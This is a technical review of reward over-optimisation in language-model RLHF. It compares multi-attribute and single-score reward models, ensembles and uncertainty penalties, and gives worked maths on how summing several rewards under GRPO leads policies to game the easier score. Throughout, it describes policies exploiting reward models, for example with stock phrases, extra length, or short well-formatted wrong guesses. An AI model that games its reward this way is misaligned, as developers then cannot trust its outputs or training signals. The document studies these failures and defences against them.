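If a Bradley-Terry model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the gold score, the gain is 1.78. Now average them with the scores of an attribute model whose correlation with gold is only 0.2, after giving both the same spread. If the two models' errors are independent, the average has a correlation of

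(0.6 + 0.2) / √(2 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.53,

and the gain falls to 1.58. In this example, the second model has to reach a correlation of about 0.33 before including it does any good. Zhang and colleagues call the weak attribute model a bottleneck, and the arithmetic agrees with them. Independent errors of this kind lower the gold curve without making it turn down, which also matches the averaged models' result.

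Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes, and even at n = 405 its KL from that policy is at most 5. PPO without a KL penalty can move much further, and it reinforces whatever earned a high score. Random reward errors partly cancel over thousands of updates, but consistent ones don't. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model gives two extra points for a stock opening phrase and the attribute model gives none. Averaging the two scores leaves one extra point, which halves the incentive without removing it. A model that ranks answers poorly can still help in this way if its consistent errors differ from the other model's.

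The researchers didn't test this explanation, and a difference between single training runs could also be due to chance. But the explanation fits what Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2, where ranking accuracy predicted the quality of best-of-16 answers far better than the quality of policies after PPO.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) gives similar evidence from an image generator trained on GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects. The model learned to draw the objects in simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding a second reward that predicts human preferences made the scenes richer and delayed the hacking, but the model could still end up relying on shortcuts if trained long enough, so the paper also recommends early stopping.

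Joint training avoids the bottleneck because the weak attribute scores never have to enter the reward.

### Win rates and the attribute profile

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare trained policies' answers to 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. The SMORM policies were trained against the pairwise head alone.

| Data for the reward models | Opponent's reward model | SMORM wins | Ties | SMORM loses |
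|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | Plain Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | Plain Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about two points, so chance can't explain these margins. The win rates don't depend on the gold model. The lead is smaller with 400,000 pairs, as we would expect if ratings matter most when pairs are scarce, but the source of the ratings also changed.

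Two features of the comparison favour SMORM. The policies appear to come from the end of training, after the gold scores of the plain model and GRM had fallen from their peaks. A developer who watched the gold score would have stopped those runs earlier, so a fair comparison would use their policies from that point. The instructions to GPT-4o also list depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so part of SMORM's lead could come from longer answers.

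The researchers scored the policies' answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes in the out-of-distribution setting with Gemma. The policy trained against the plain model scored higher on complexity and verbosity but lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The policy trained against SMORM's pairwise head scored higher on all five.

SMORM's own attribute head produced these scores, which makes the second result much weaker than the first. The attribute head reads the same features as the pairwise head that the SMORM policy was trained to please. If the policy found a phrase that wrongly pushes up a feature both heads use, its pairwise score and its predicted correctness would rise together, and the profile would show an improvement. The baseline policy had no chance to exploit SMORM's features, so its profile is more credible, and it fits the familiar picture of a policy that learns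 to write longer and more elaborate answers. (Verbosity rose for both policies, which isn't necessarily an improvement.)

ArmoRM could easily have scored the same answers, since it has heads for the HelpSteer attributes on a different backbone. A few hundred human ratings would have been even better.

### How far to trust the gold model

The gold model is public, and its model card, Ray2333's *reward model Mistral 7B instruct Unified Feedback*, reports 77.4% accuracy on test pairs. A SMORM model with a Gemma backbone, trained on 400,000 pairs, reaches 76.0% on unseen Unified-Feedback pairs. The gold model is therefore hardly more accurate than the best of the models similar to those it is used to evaluate. It scores 52.9% on RewardBench's harder chat questions, which is close to chance. If a policy learned to write polished answers with subtle mistakes, this gold model would probably miss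 the mistakes.

A gold model's accuracy matters less if the proxies are trained on its labels, because its preferences are then the ground truth by definition. Yang and colleagues relabelled their 20,000 pairs with the gold model before training the proxies, as Gao and colleagues had done in their original design. Zhang and colleagues describe no relabelling. Without it, the gold model and the smaller in-distribution proxies are trained on the same data, and any bias in that data, such as a preference for long answers, can raise both the gold and proxy scores.

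Conversely, out of distribution, a proxy that has faithfully learned the preferences in the Skywork pairs can lose gold score because Unified-Feedback's annotators had different preferences. The decline would look like over-optimisation even though the policy had not exploited a flaw in the proxy. The gold model's training data may also favour reward models that have learned from ratings, because two of its eight sources are versions of UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings of answers.

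The comparison with GRM is also hard to interpret because the two papers report different results for GRM. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score throughout PPO, with both backbones. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, which used the same policy, gold model and number of pairs, the gold score rose quickly and then fell. The labels may differ, and the rerun's settings may have suited GRM badly, as they seem to have in the same paper's test of loss weights. Until someone runs both methods with settings that reproduce GRM's original curves, the results don't show which method resists over-optimisation better.

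The models are also small. A 2-billion-parameter policy is less able to find unusual exploits than current models, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger proxies are harder to over-optimise. Larger policies and larger proxies would therefore have opposite effects on over-optimisation, so we can't tell from these results whether the advantage of joint training would grow or shrink with scale.

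### Protecting a single score without ratings

GRM keeps the layer that predicts the next word, which other reward models discard, and trains it alongside the reward head. In the simplest version, the loss for each pair is

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss − α × log σ(β × log-probability of the chosen answer),

where the log-probability comes from the word-prediction layer. Zhang and colleagues, who say they followed the original implementation, list α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The second term looks negligible but isn't. If an answer has 200 tokens and the network gives each a probability of one half, its log-probability is −139, and the second term adds 0.14 to the loss. An undecided pair has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69.

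Yang and colleagues give two reasons for adding this term. First, a reward head starts with random weights, and the large early corrections can distort features that the backbone learned in pre-training. Continuing to train the model to predict text limits this distortion. Second, they derive the term from an adversarial objective, in which the reward model is trained to fit the preference pairs while a hypothetical policy is trained to maximise the reward it receives from that model, although their method relaxes some steps of the derivation.

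In best-of-n tests with Mistral, GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5 and the plain model about 0.5. When 25% of the training labels were deliberately reversed, most reward models were over-optimised more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. GRM and SMORM both train the backbone on a second task as well as ranking pairs. If GRM's task of predicting text is enough to produce a large gain, some of SMORM's gain may come from having a second task at all rather than from the information about quality in the ratings.

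Ensembles are an older defence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several Bradley-Terry models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the models' scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, while PPO also needed a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't end it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

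Yang and colleagues also tested ensembles of three models. The ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than a single model did, especially when the lowest of the three scores was used as the reward, but not as well as GRM. A Bradley-Terry model averaged with an attribute model is also a kind of ensemble. The two models were trained on different kinds of label, which should make their errors less alike, but one was much weaker than the other.

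Running several large networks on every answer takes a lot of computation, which newer methods try to avoid. *UMM-RM* trains several experts inside one reward model and then merges them, so a single network gives the final score. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* traces over-optimisation to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much, which makes the model overconfident. In its tests with 8-billion-parameter reward models, a more robust model produced a policy with answers 40% shorter and a win rate 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers.

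*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that needs no training. The method searches the feature space for directions associated with known exploits, such as persuasive presentation, and removes them from the reward head's weights. If the head has weights (0.7, 0.5) and the second feature tracks presentation, the repaired head has weights (0.7, 0). As with ODIN, someone has to identify the exploit first. The paper tests eight open single-score reward models on a benchmark aimed at fields such as law and compliance, and they failed badly on some kinds of exploit.

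### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen, so a cautious developer can mark such answers down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. On a familiar kind of answer it predicts the features well, and on a strange one it makes large errors. Each answer's score becomes

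reward − λ × squared error of the predicted features.

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the main reward model was an older one trained on OpenAssistant data. A program can check the benchmark answers, so the tests needed no gold model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512, where the KL is about 5.2.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
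|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Selecting answers by reward alone led to over-optimisation on all three benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, almost none of the selected answers were correct when 512 samples were drawn. The penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its effect carried over to other subjects, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K prompts.

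The middle row is more surprising. The penalty measures only how typical an answer is, not whether it is right, yet on two of the benchmarks, selecting by the penalty alone gave better answers than combining it with the reward model. Much of the benefit on those two benchmarks came from ignoring a bad reward. The reward helped a little on GSM8K, where putting 80% of the weight on the penalty gave 81.0% accuracy at n = 512, compared with 79.8% for the penalty alone and 71.2% for the reward alone in the same set of runs.

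Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with linear rewards, that their method's expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n sampling grows at least as fast as √log n. The method relies only on the backbone's features, so it would work equally well with an attribute head. They tested it on single-score models with best-of-n sampling. A policy trained with PPO against the penalised score might learn to produce responses that look familiar but still exploit the reward.

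### Attribute rewards outside SMORM

Researchers trained policies on separate qualities before SMORM. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF. For long answers to questions, this method used separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. The policy received rewards during the answer, for instance after each sentence, and not just one score at the end. In both automatic and human evaluation, this gave better answers than training with a single reward model based on preferences. The researchers could also make the policy favour one quality over another by changing the weights on the reward models.

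Fine-Grained RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF in two ways. Its feedback is divided by type of error, and it is attached to particular passages. Telling a policy which sentence is false may help much more than giving it a separate correctness score for the whole answer. The attribute heads in SMORM, ArmoRM and NVIDIA's models give separate scores only for the whole answer, so the success of Fine-Grained RLHF is limited evidence for them.

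The human votes come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, in which Frick, Li and colleagues describe the PPE benchmark. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, each with a different reward model, keeping everything else the same. Before this training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected those it scored highest. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

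| Reward model | Outputs | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | One | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | One | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | One | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | One | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Several attributes | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| No further training | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | One | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | One | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
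| InternLM2-20B | One | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | Several attributes | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

On the usual Arena scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The policy trained with ArmoRM gained 11 points over the untrained policy, which corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons, and the intervals overlap. The policy trained with Nemotron was no better than the one it started from, although Nemotron was by far the largest reward model in the test and scores 92.0 on RewardBench. That policy came last, but the bottom four are within four points of one another, so its rank means little.

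Single-output models took the first four places and three of the last four, so the number of outputs evidently didn't decide the result. The votes aren't enough to tell whether attribute ratings help or hurt on average, because only two of the models were multi-attribute and those two also differ from the rest in size and training data. But the votes do show that a multi-attribute reward model can score well on a benchmark and still fail to improve a policy at all.

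Nemotron's low accuracy on human preferences may help explain its result. On the harder prompts in PPE, it agreed with people on 59.3% of pairs, slightly less than the 59.8% for a baseline that uses only verbosity. ArmoRM scored 60.6%. But OffsetBias scored only 59.1% on the same prompts and produced one of the best policies, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its worst category of prompt predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any single weak area during training.

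DPO is a mild test of that idea. All the answers existed before training began, so the policy couldn't search for new ones that the reward model would overrate. Picking the best of 16 also gives a KL of at most 1.84. Frick and colleagues warn that other measures may matter more for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. Repeating the experiment with PPO, using the same nine reward models and collecting human votes at several points in training, would put multi-attribute rewards under the optimisation pressure that Zhang and colleagues applied to SMORM, without relying on a gold model.

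## When does adding up several scores create new ways to game the reward?

A weighted sum lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another, so a policy can raise the total by pursuing whichever score is easiest to earn. In 2026, two groups of researchers showed that this can ruin a policy even when every score is accurate. This happens when one score is much easier to earn than the one the developer cares about most, and few answers earn both.

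The most effective remedy so far is to count the easy score only when an answer also earns the main score. Attribute scores from a single reward model tend to rise together, which should make the failure milder, but researchers have barely tested this case.

### A policy that stopped solving problems

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems. Each answer received three rewards between 0 and 1:

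- The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is right.
- The format reward is 1 if the text consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- The length reward is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

A program calculates all three, so there is no reward model to fool. The researchers added them with equal weights and trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

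advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The policy had learned to write much shorter, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

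Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Because the rewards are summed, a correct but badly formatted answer can get the same total as a wrong but well formatted one. Correct answers then become rare, which makes recovery difficult because GRPO can't reinforce correct answers in a group that has none. If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain no correct one 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, but 47% of the time at 0.090.

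The sum itself may favour guessing, although they describe the result as a trap that keeps the policy from a better solution. Suppose a short guess is right 5% of the time, so it earns 2.05 on average. A full attempt runs out of space half the time and earns nothing. When it finishes, it is right 60% of the time and earns 2.6 on average, so its overall average is 0.5 × 2.6, or 1.3. With these numbers, even a perfect optimiser would guess.

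The table shows average scores on three sets of test problems, out of 100:

| Weights in training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, and doubling the weight on accuracy still left it 10 points below the untrained model. The average of the three scores is a poor guide here because it is lower for the most accurate policy than for either policy with fixed weights. Fixed weights don't always reduce accuracy, though. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed equal weights raised it from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6.

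### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues' adaptive method recalculates the weights as training proceeds, using three signals for each reward. With their default settings for mathematics, the signals are

shortfall = softplus(5 × (average across all rewards − average of this reward))

volatility = 1 + standard deviation / average of this reward

progress = softplus(−5 × recent change in this reward),

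where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with z. The shortfall signal is large when a reward lags behind the others, the volatility signal when it varies a lot between answers, and the progress signal when it has stalled or fallen. Multiplying the three gives a reward's priority, and the method rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose all three rewards are either 0 or 1, with steady averages of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.95 for both format and length. The shortfall signal is 2.43 for accuracy and 0.27 for each of the others. The volatility signal is 2.73 for accuracy and 1.23 for each of the others, and the progress signals are equal. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.73, while format and length get 0.14 each. A wrong answer with good format and length now earns 0.27, while a correct answer with bad formatting earns at least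 2.73.

With weights like these, the policy is training almost entirely on accuracy. The researchers don't report results for a policy trained on accuracy alone, so we can't tell whether adapting the weights achieves more than dropping the other two rewards would.

The gain over the untrained model may also be smaller than 4.8 points. Yuan and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of settings once, and the 60.7 comes from the best one. The other 11 average 57.4, which is 1.5 points above the untrained model. All 12 did far better than fixed equal weights with GRPO. But fixed weights lowered accuracy much less with two other training algorithms, to 54.3 with PPO and 52.5 with GDPO, a variant of GRPO.

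### Why equal treatment favours the easier score

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain the failure with a small mathematical model. There is a main score, such as correctness, and a secondary score, such as brevity, and an answer either earns each one or doesn't. The policy chooses between three behaviours:

- The easy behaviour, such as a short guess, always earns the secondary score. With probability a, it earns the main score too.
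- The main behaviour, such as working through the problem, earns both scores with probability a. Otherwise it earns the main score alone with probability b, and nothing with probability 1 − b.
- The third behaviour earns nothing.

Let f(main, secondary) be the reward after combining the two scores. Equal treatment means f(1,0) = f(0,1), so an answer that earns only the main score gets the same reward as one that earns only the secondary score.

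Both behaviours earn f(1,1) with probability a. The rest of the time, the easy behaviour is certain of the reward for a single score, while the main behaviour gets it only with probability b. The easy behaviour therefore leads by

gap = (1 − a)(1 − b)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and a plain sum, the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The easy behaviour earns the secondary score every time and the main score 10% of the time, so its average reward is 1.10. The main behaviour earns the main score 91% of the time and the secondary score 10% of the time, so its average reward is 1.01. The sum therefore favours the easy behaviour by 0.09, even though it succeeds at the main task far less often.

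Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up choosing the easy behaviour from any starting point, as long as a and b are both below 1. The proof also requires a rule for combining the scores that treats them equally and gives more for one score than for none. It follows the average update instead of the random updates of a real run. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the main behaviour and a 5% chance of the easy one. The main behaviour gained ground at first, so a developer who looked only at the early steps would have thought that training was working. After about 10,000 updates, the policy had a more than 99% chance of choosing the easy behaviour.

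Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If correctness and brevity were equally valuable, the short guess would be the right choice. The failure arises because developers usually add a brevity reward to get shorter correct answers, but the sum rewards brevity even when the answer is wrong.

GRPO can cancel the effect of lowering the secondary score's weight. Suppose none of the eight answers in a group is correct, one is short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1 for the short answer and 0 for the other seven. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the 0.1, so the short answer gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the same as it would with a weight of 1. Such groups are common on hard problems. This may also be why doubling the weight on accuracy helped so little in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

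### Crediting the secondary score only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, uses the reward

main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it gets both scores, 0.5 if it gets only the main score, and 0 otherwise. (This gate is unrelated to ArmoRM's gating network.) In the worked example, the easy behaviour now averages 0.10 and the main behaviour averages 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then settles on the main behaviour from any starting point if a is below 1 and b is above 0.

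They tested this on hard mathematics problems with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems where at least one of four answers is correct.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
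| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the plain sum, the policy wrote just a guess in the required format. It still beat the untrained model, but only because the untrained model usually hit the 512-token limit before finishing. With the gate, the policy solved nearly as many problems as when trained on correctness alone, and used 44% fewer tokens.

The method can also choose the main score. Li and colleagues train a separate policy on each score alone for 300 steps, then pick the score whose policy has moved the least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a score with an easy exploit pulls the policy towards text the starting model would almost never write. The secondary scores moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method picked correctness every time. Most developers already know which score matters most to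 them, so the gate is the more useful part. Li and colleagues caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a score reflects what people want.

### Other rules on the same problems

Li and colleagues built their own versions of several other rules and trained policies with them in the same way. Besides brevity, they tested a secondary score that rewards negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a is close to zero. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that are correct.

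| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.0 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Plain sum | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × secondary | 15.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 49.2 |
| Constraint | 12.7 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 12.5 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Each score normalised | 13.7 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
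| Secondary score dropped at random | 16.6 | 20.3 | 2.8 | 48.8 |
| Gate | 28.2 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 51.0 |

Only the gate works in all four settings, but these are extreme tests with yes-or-no scores, and some of the rules were designed for different conditions.

The constraint comes from Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). In Li and colleagues' version, the reward is correctness + ν × secondary. The multiplier ν starts at 0.5, rises while fewer than half of the answers earn the secondary score, and falls once more than half do. When nearly every answer was short, ν fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the policy never recovered. This is good evidence for Yuan and colleagues' idea of a trap, because by then the total reward no longer favoured short guesses, but the policy wrote too few full solutions to learn from. A constraint that set a minimum for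 correctness instead might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

The log-sigmoid sum that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed can't help with yes-or-no scores. In this version, each score contributes log σ(2) = −0.13 if the answer earns it and log σ(−2) = −2.13 if not. The difference is 2, so the new reward is twice the plain sum minus a constant. GRPO removes the factor and the constant, which makes the two rules identical. With graded scores, the log-sigmoid sum favours balanced answers, so we can't infer from its failure on yes-or-no scores how it would perform on attribute scores.

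### Normalising each score separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO loses information when it normalises the sum of several scores. If two answers each receive two yes-or-no scores, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO normalises each score within the group before adding, so totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41.

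This helps when one answer is better on both scores, but not when the two scores conflict. If one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, the normalised scores cancel and GDPO also gives both answers the same advantage. The same happens with three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Their normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues use this example but incorrectly say that GDPO gives the answers non-zero advantages.

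The experimental evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO, and it also did much better than GRPO with Yuan and colleagues' fixed weights. But MO-GRPO, a similar method, collapsed in all four settings of Li and colleagues' comparison, where it is the "each score normalised" row. Liu and colleagues also note that when one reward is much easier than another, a policy often maximises the easier one whatever its weight. In such cases they recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, which is the same idea as the gate.

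### Keeping the secondary score in line with the main one

A gate only withholds credit from answers that fail. Among answers that pass, the secondary score can still reverse the order set by the main one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO normalises a correctness score and a gated length score within groups of eight answers. In one group, all eight answers are correct, but one has a length score 0.01 below the rest. Normalising magnifies this difference, and the answer gets a combined score of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, and each wrong answer gets −1.87. GDPO therefore penalises the policy more for a correct answer that is slightly too long than for a wrong one.

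CONCUR changes the secondary scores as little as possible while making them agree with the main score's order. Suppose three answers, from worst to best on the main score, have normalised secondary scores of 0.58, −1.15 and 0.58. The first two are in the wrong order, so CONCUR replaces both with their average, which gives −0.29, −0.29 and 0.58. By default, it also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with a perfect main score.

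Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. On every model, CONCUR's average over 15 benchmarks was more than four points higher than GDPO's. With Qwen3-4B, dropping the gated secondary scores altogether raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points over GDPO but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

The writing task is closest to attribute scores. Its main score came from a language model that checked answers against a rubric, and one of its secondary scores from a reward model. By the end of GDPO training, more than half of the reward model's influence went against the rubric's ranking. With Qwen3-4B, CONCUR raised the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. However, the same language model judged both the training and benchmark answers, and the gains over GDPO were smaller with a second judge. If the rubric judge makes consistent errors,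 CONCUR will also align the secondary scores with those errors.

### Dropping scores at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model marks as met or not. At each training step, they left out a random share of the criteria, dropping the same ones for every answer to a given prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore doesn't earn credit at every step.

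A weaker model graded the answers during training, and a stronger one provided a gold score. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. Dropping about half of the criteria slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it, as the gold score still fell by 16.4 points after peaking at 69.8.

The problem here is partly different, because the weaker model often credited answers with meeting criteria that the stronger model marked as unmet. In Li and colleagues' tests, where the program measured both scores correctly, random dropping failed in three of four settings. Yang and colleagues' own analysis suggests this is because dropping criteria, on average, only shrinks the differences in total reward between answers, which leaves the same answer ahead. Any benefit must come from the random variation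 it adds, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion.

If three criteria reward nearly the same behaviour and the method drops each independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of them still rewards that behaviour. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all half the time, and in their experiments this gave higher gold scores in both subjects at every model size. By the same logic, dropping HelpSteer2's correctness score would change little if the helpfulness score stayed in the sum.

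Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. In the medical task, its gold score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights and 30.1 with half of the criteria dropped. Yuan and colleagues' volatility signal also favours scores that vary, but it helped, perhaps because their most variable score was accuracy, which a program had checked. If a score varies because the judge is unreliable, extra weight increases the reward for exploiting the judge's errors.

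### Giving less weight to widely spread ratings

The rule in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to attributes with widely spread ratings. The researchers had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. They measured the spread of each rule's ratings by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers with a given rating. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 between entropy and accuracy in one dataset. Each rule's weight is therefore proportional to

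exp(−H/2).

A rule that gives every answer the same rating has an entropy of zero. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five values has an entropy of log 5, or 1.61, and gets 45% as much weight as the first.

With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, these weights scored 88.5 on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a trained gating network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The researchers didn't train a policy, so these results don't show whether the weights make a reward harder to exploit.

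Entropy also doesn't directly measure reliability. A rule that rates every preferred answer 5 and every rejected answer 1 is perfectly accurate but has an entropy of 0.69. A rule that rates every answer 5 has zero entropy but can't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The accompanying theorem shows that training gives little weight to a rule that doesn't rate preferred answers higher, which is different from having widely spread ratings.

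On HelpSteer2, the entropy rule would probably do harm. Ratings for helpfulness and correctness have nearly twice the standard deviation of those for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they probably have higher entropy too. The rule would then give the least weight to the two attributes that best predict which answer people prefer.

### Do correlated attribute scores run the same risk?

Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on attribute scores from a learned reward model. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, and the reward combined ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These are the average scores on new prompts, out of 100:

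| Policy | No training | Fixed equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

With fixed weights, all three attributes improved in both models, so none improved at the expense of another. Adaptive weights added only about half a point in single runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the high correlation between the three scores, but don't report the correlation.

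But ArmoRM supplied the scores for both training and testing, so these are proxy scores. Qwen's 21-point rise could reflect better answers or answers that exploit flaws in ArmoRM, and only an independent judge could distinguish the two. The experiment shows that training on the sum didn't force a trade-off among these three scores, which is a much weaker result than showing that correctness improved.

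Li and colleagues' formula also suggests that correlated scores are safer. If the easy behaviour earns the main score 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and b = 0.9, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01. More importantly, the policy then loses little by choosing the easy behaviour, which succeeds at the main task 90% of the time instead of 99%. Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so they may be close to this case.

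Verbosity is different because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06 and a policy can raise it just by writing more. A plain average of the five attributes therefore includes a score that is easy to game, much like those in the mathematics experiments, except that it rewards long answers instead of short ones. Leaving verbosity out of the average removes this direct reward for length.

A correlation measured on ordinary answers may also not hold during training. If the policy learns to raise predicted helpfulness without being correct, the value of a falls, whatever the correlation in the dataset.

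If a stock phrase raises every attribute score at once, any combining rule that rewards higher scores will reward the phrase. If the rule includes a gate on predicted correctness, the policy can pass it by exploiting the correctness head alone. Zhang and colleagues' attribute model trained only on HelpSteer2 gave almost the same average correctness score to correct answers and to subtly wrong answers in the same style, so a gate based on that head would credit many of the wrong answers.
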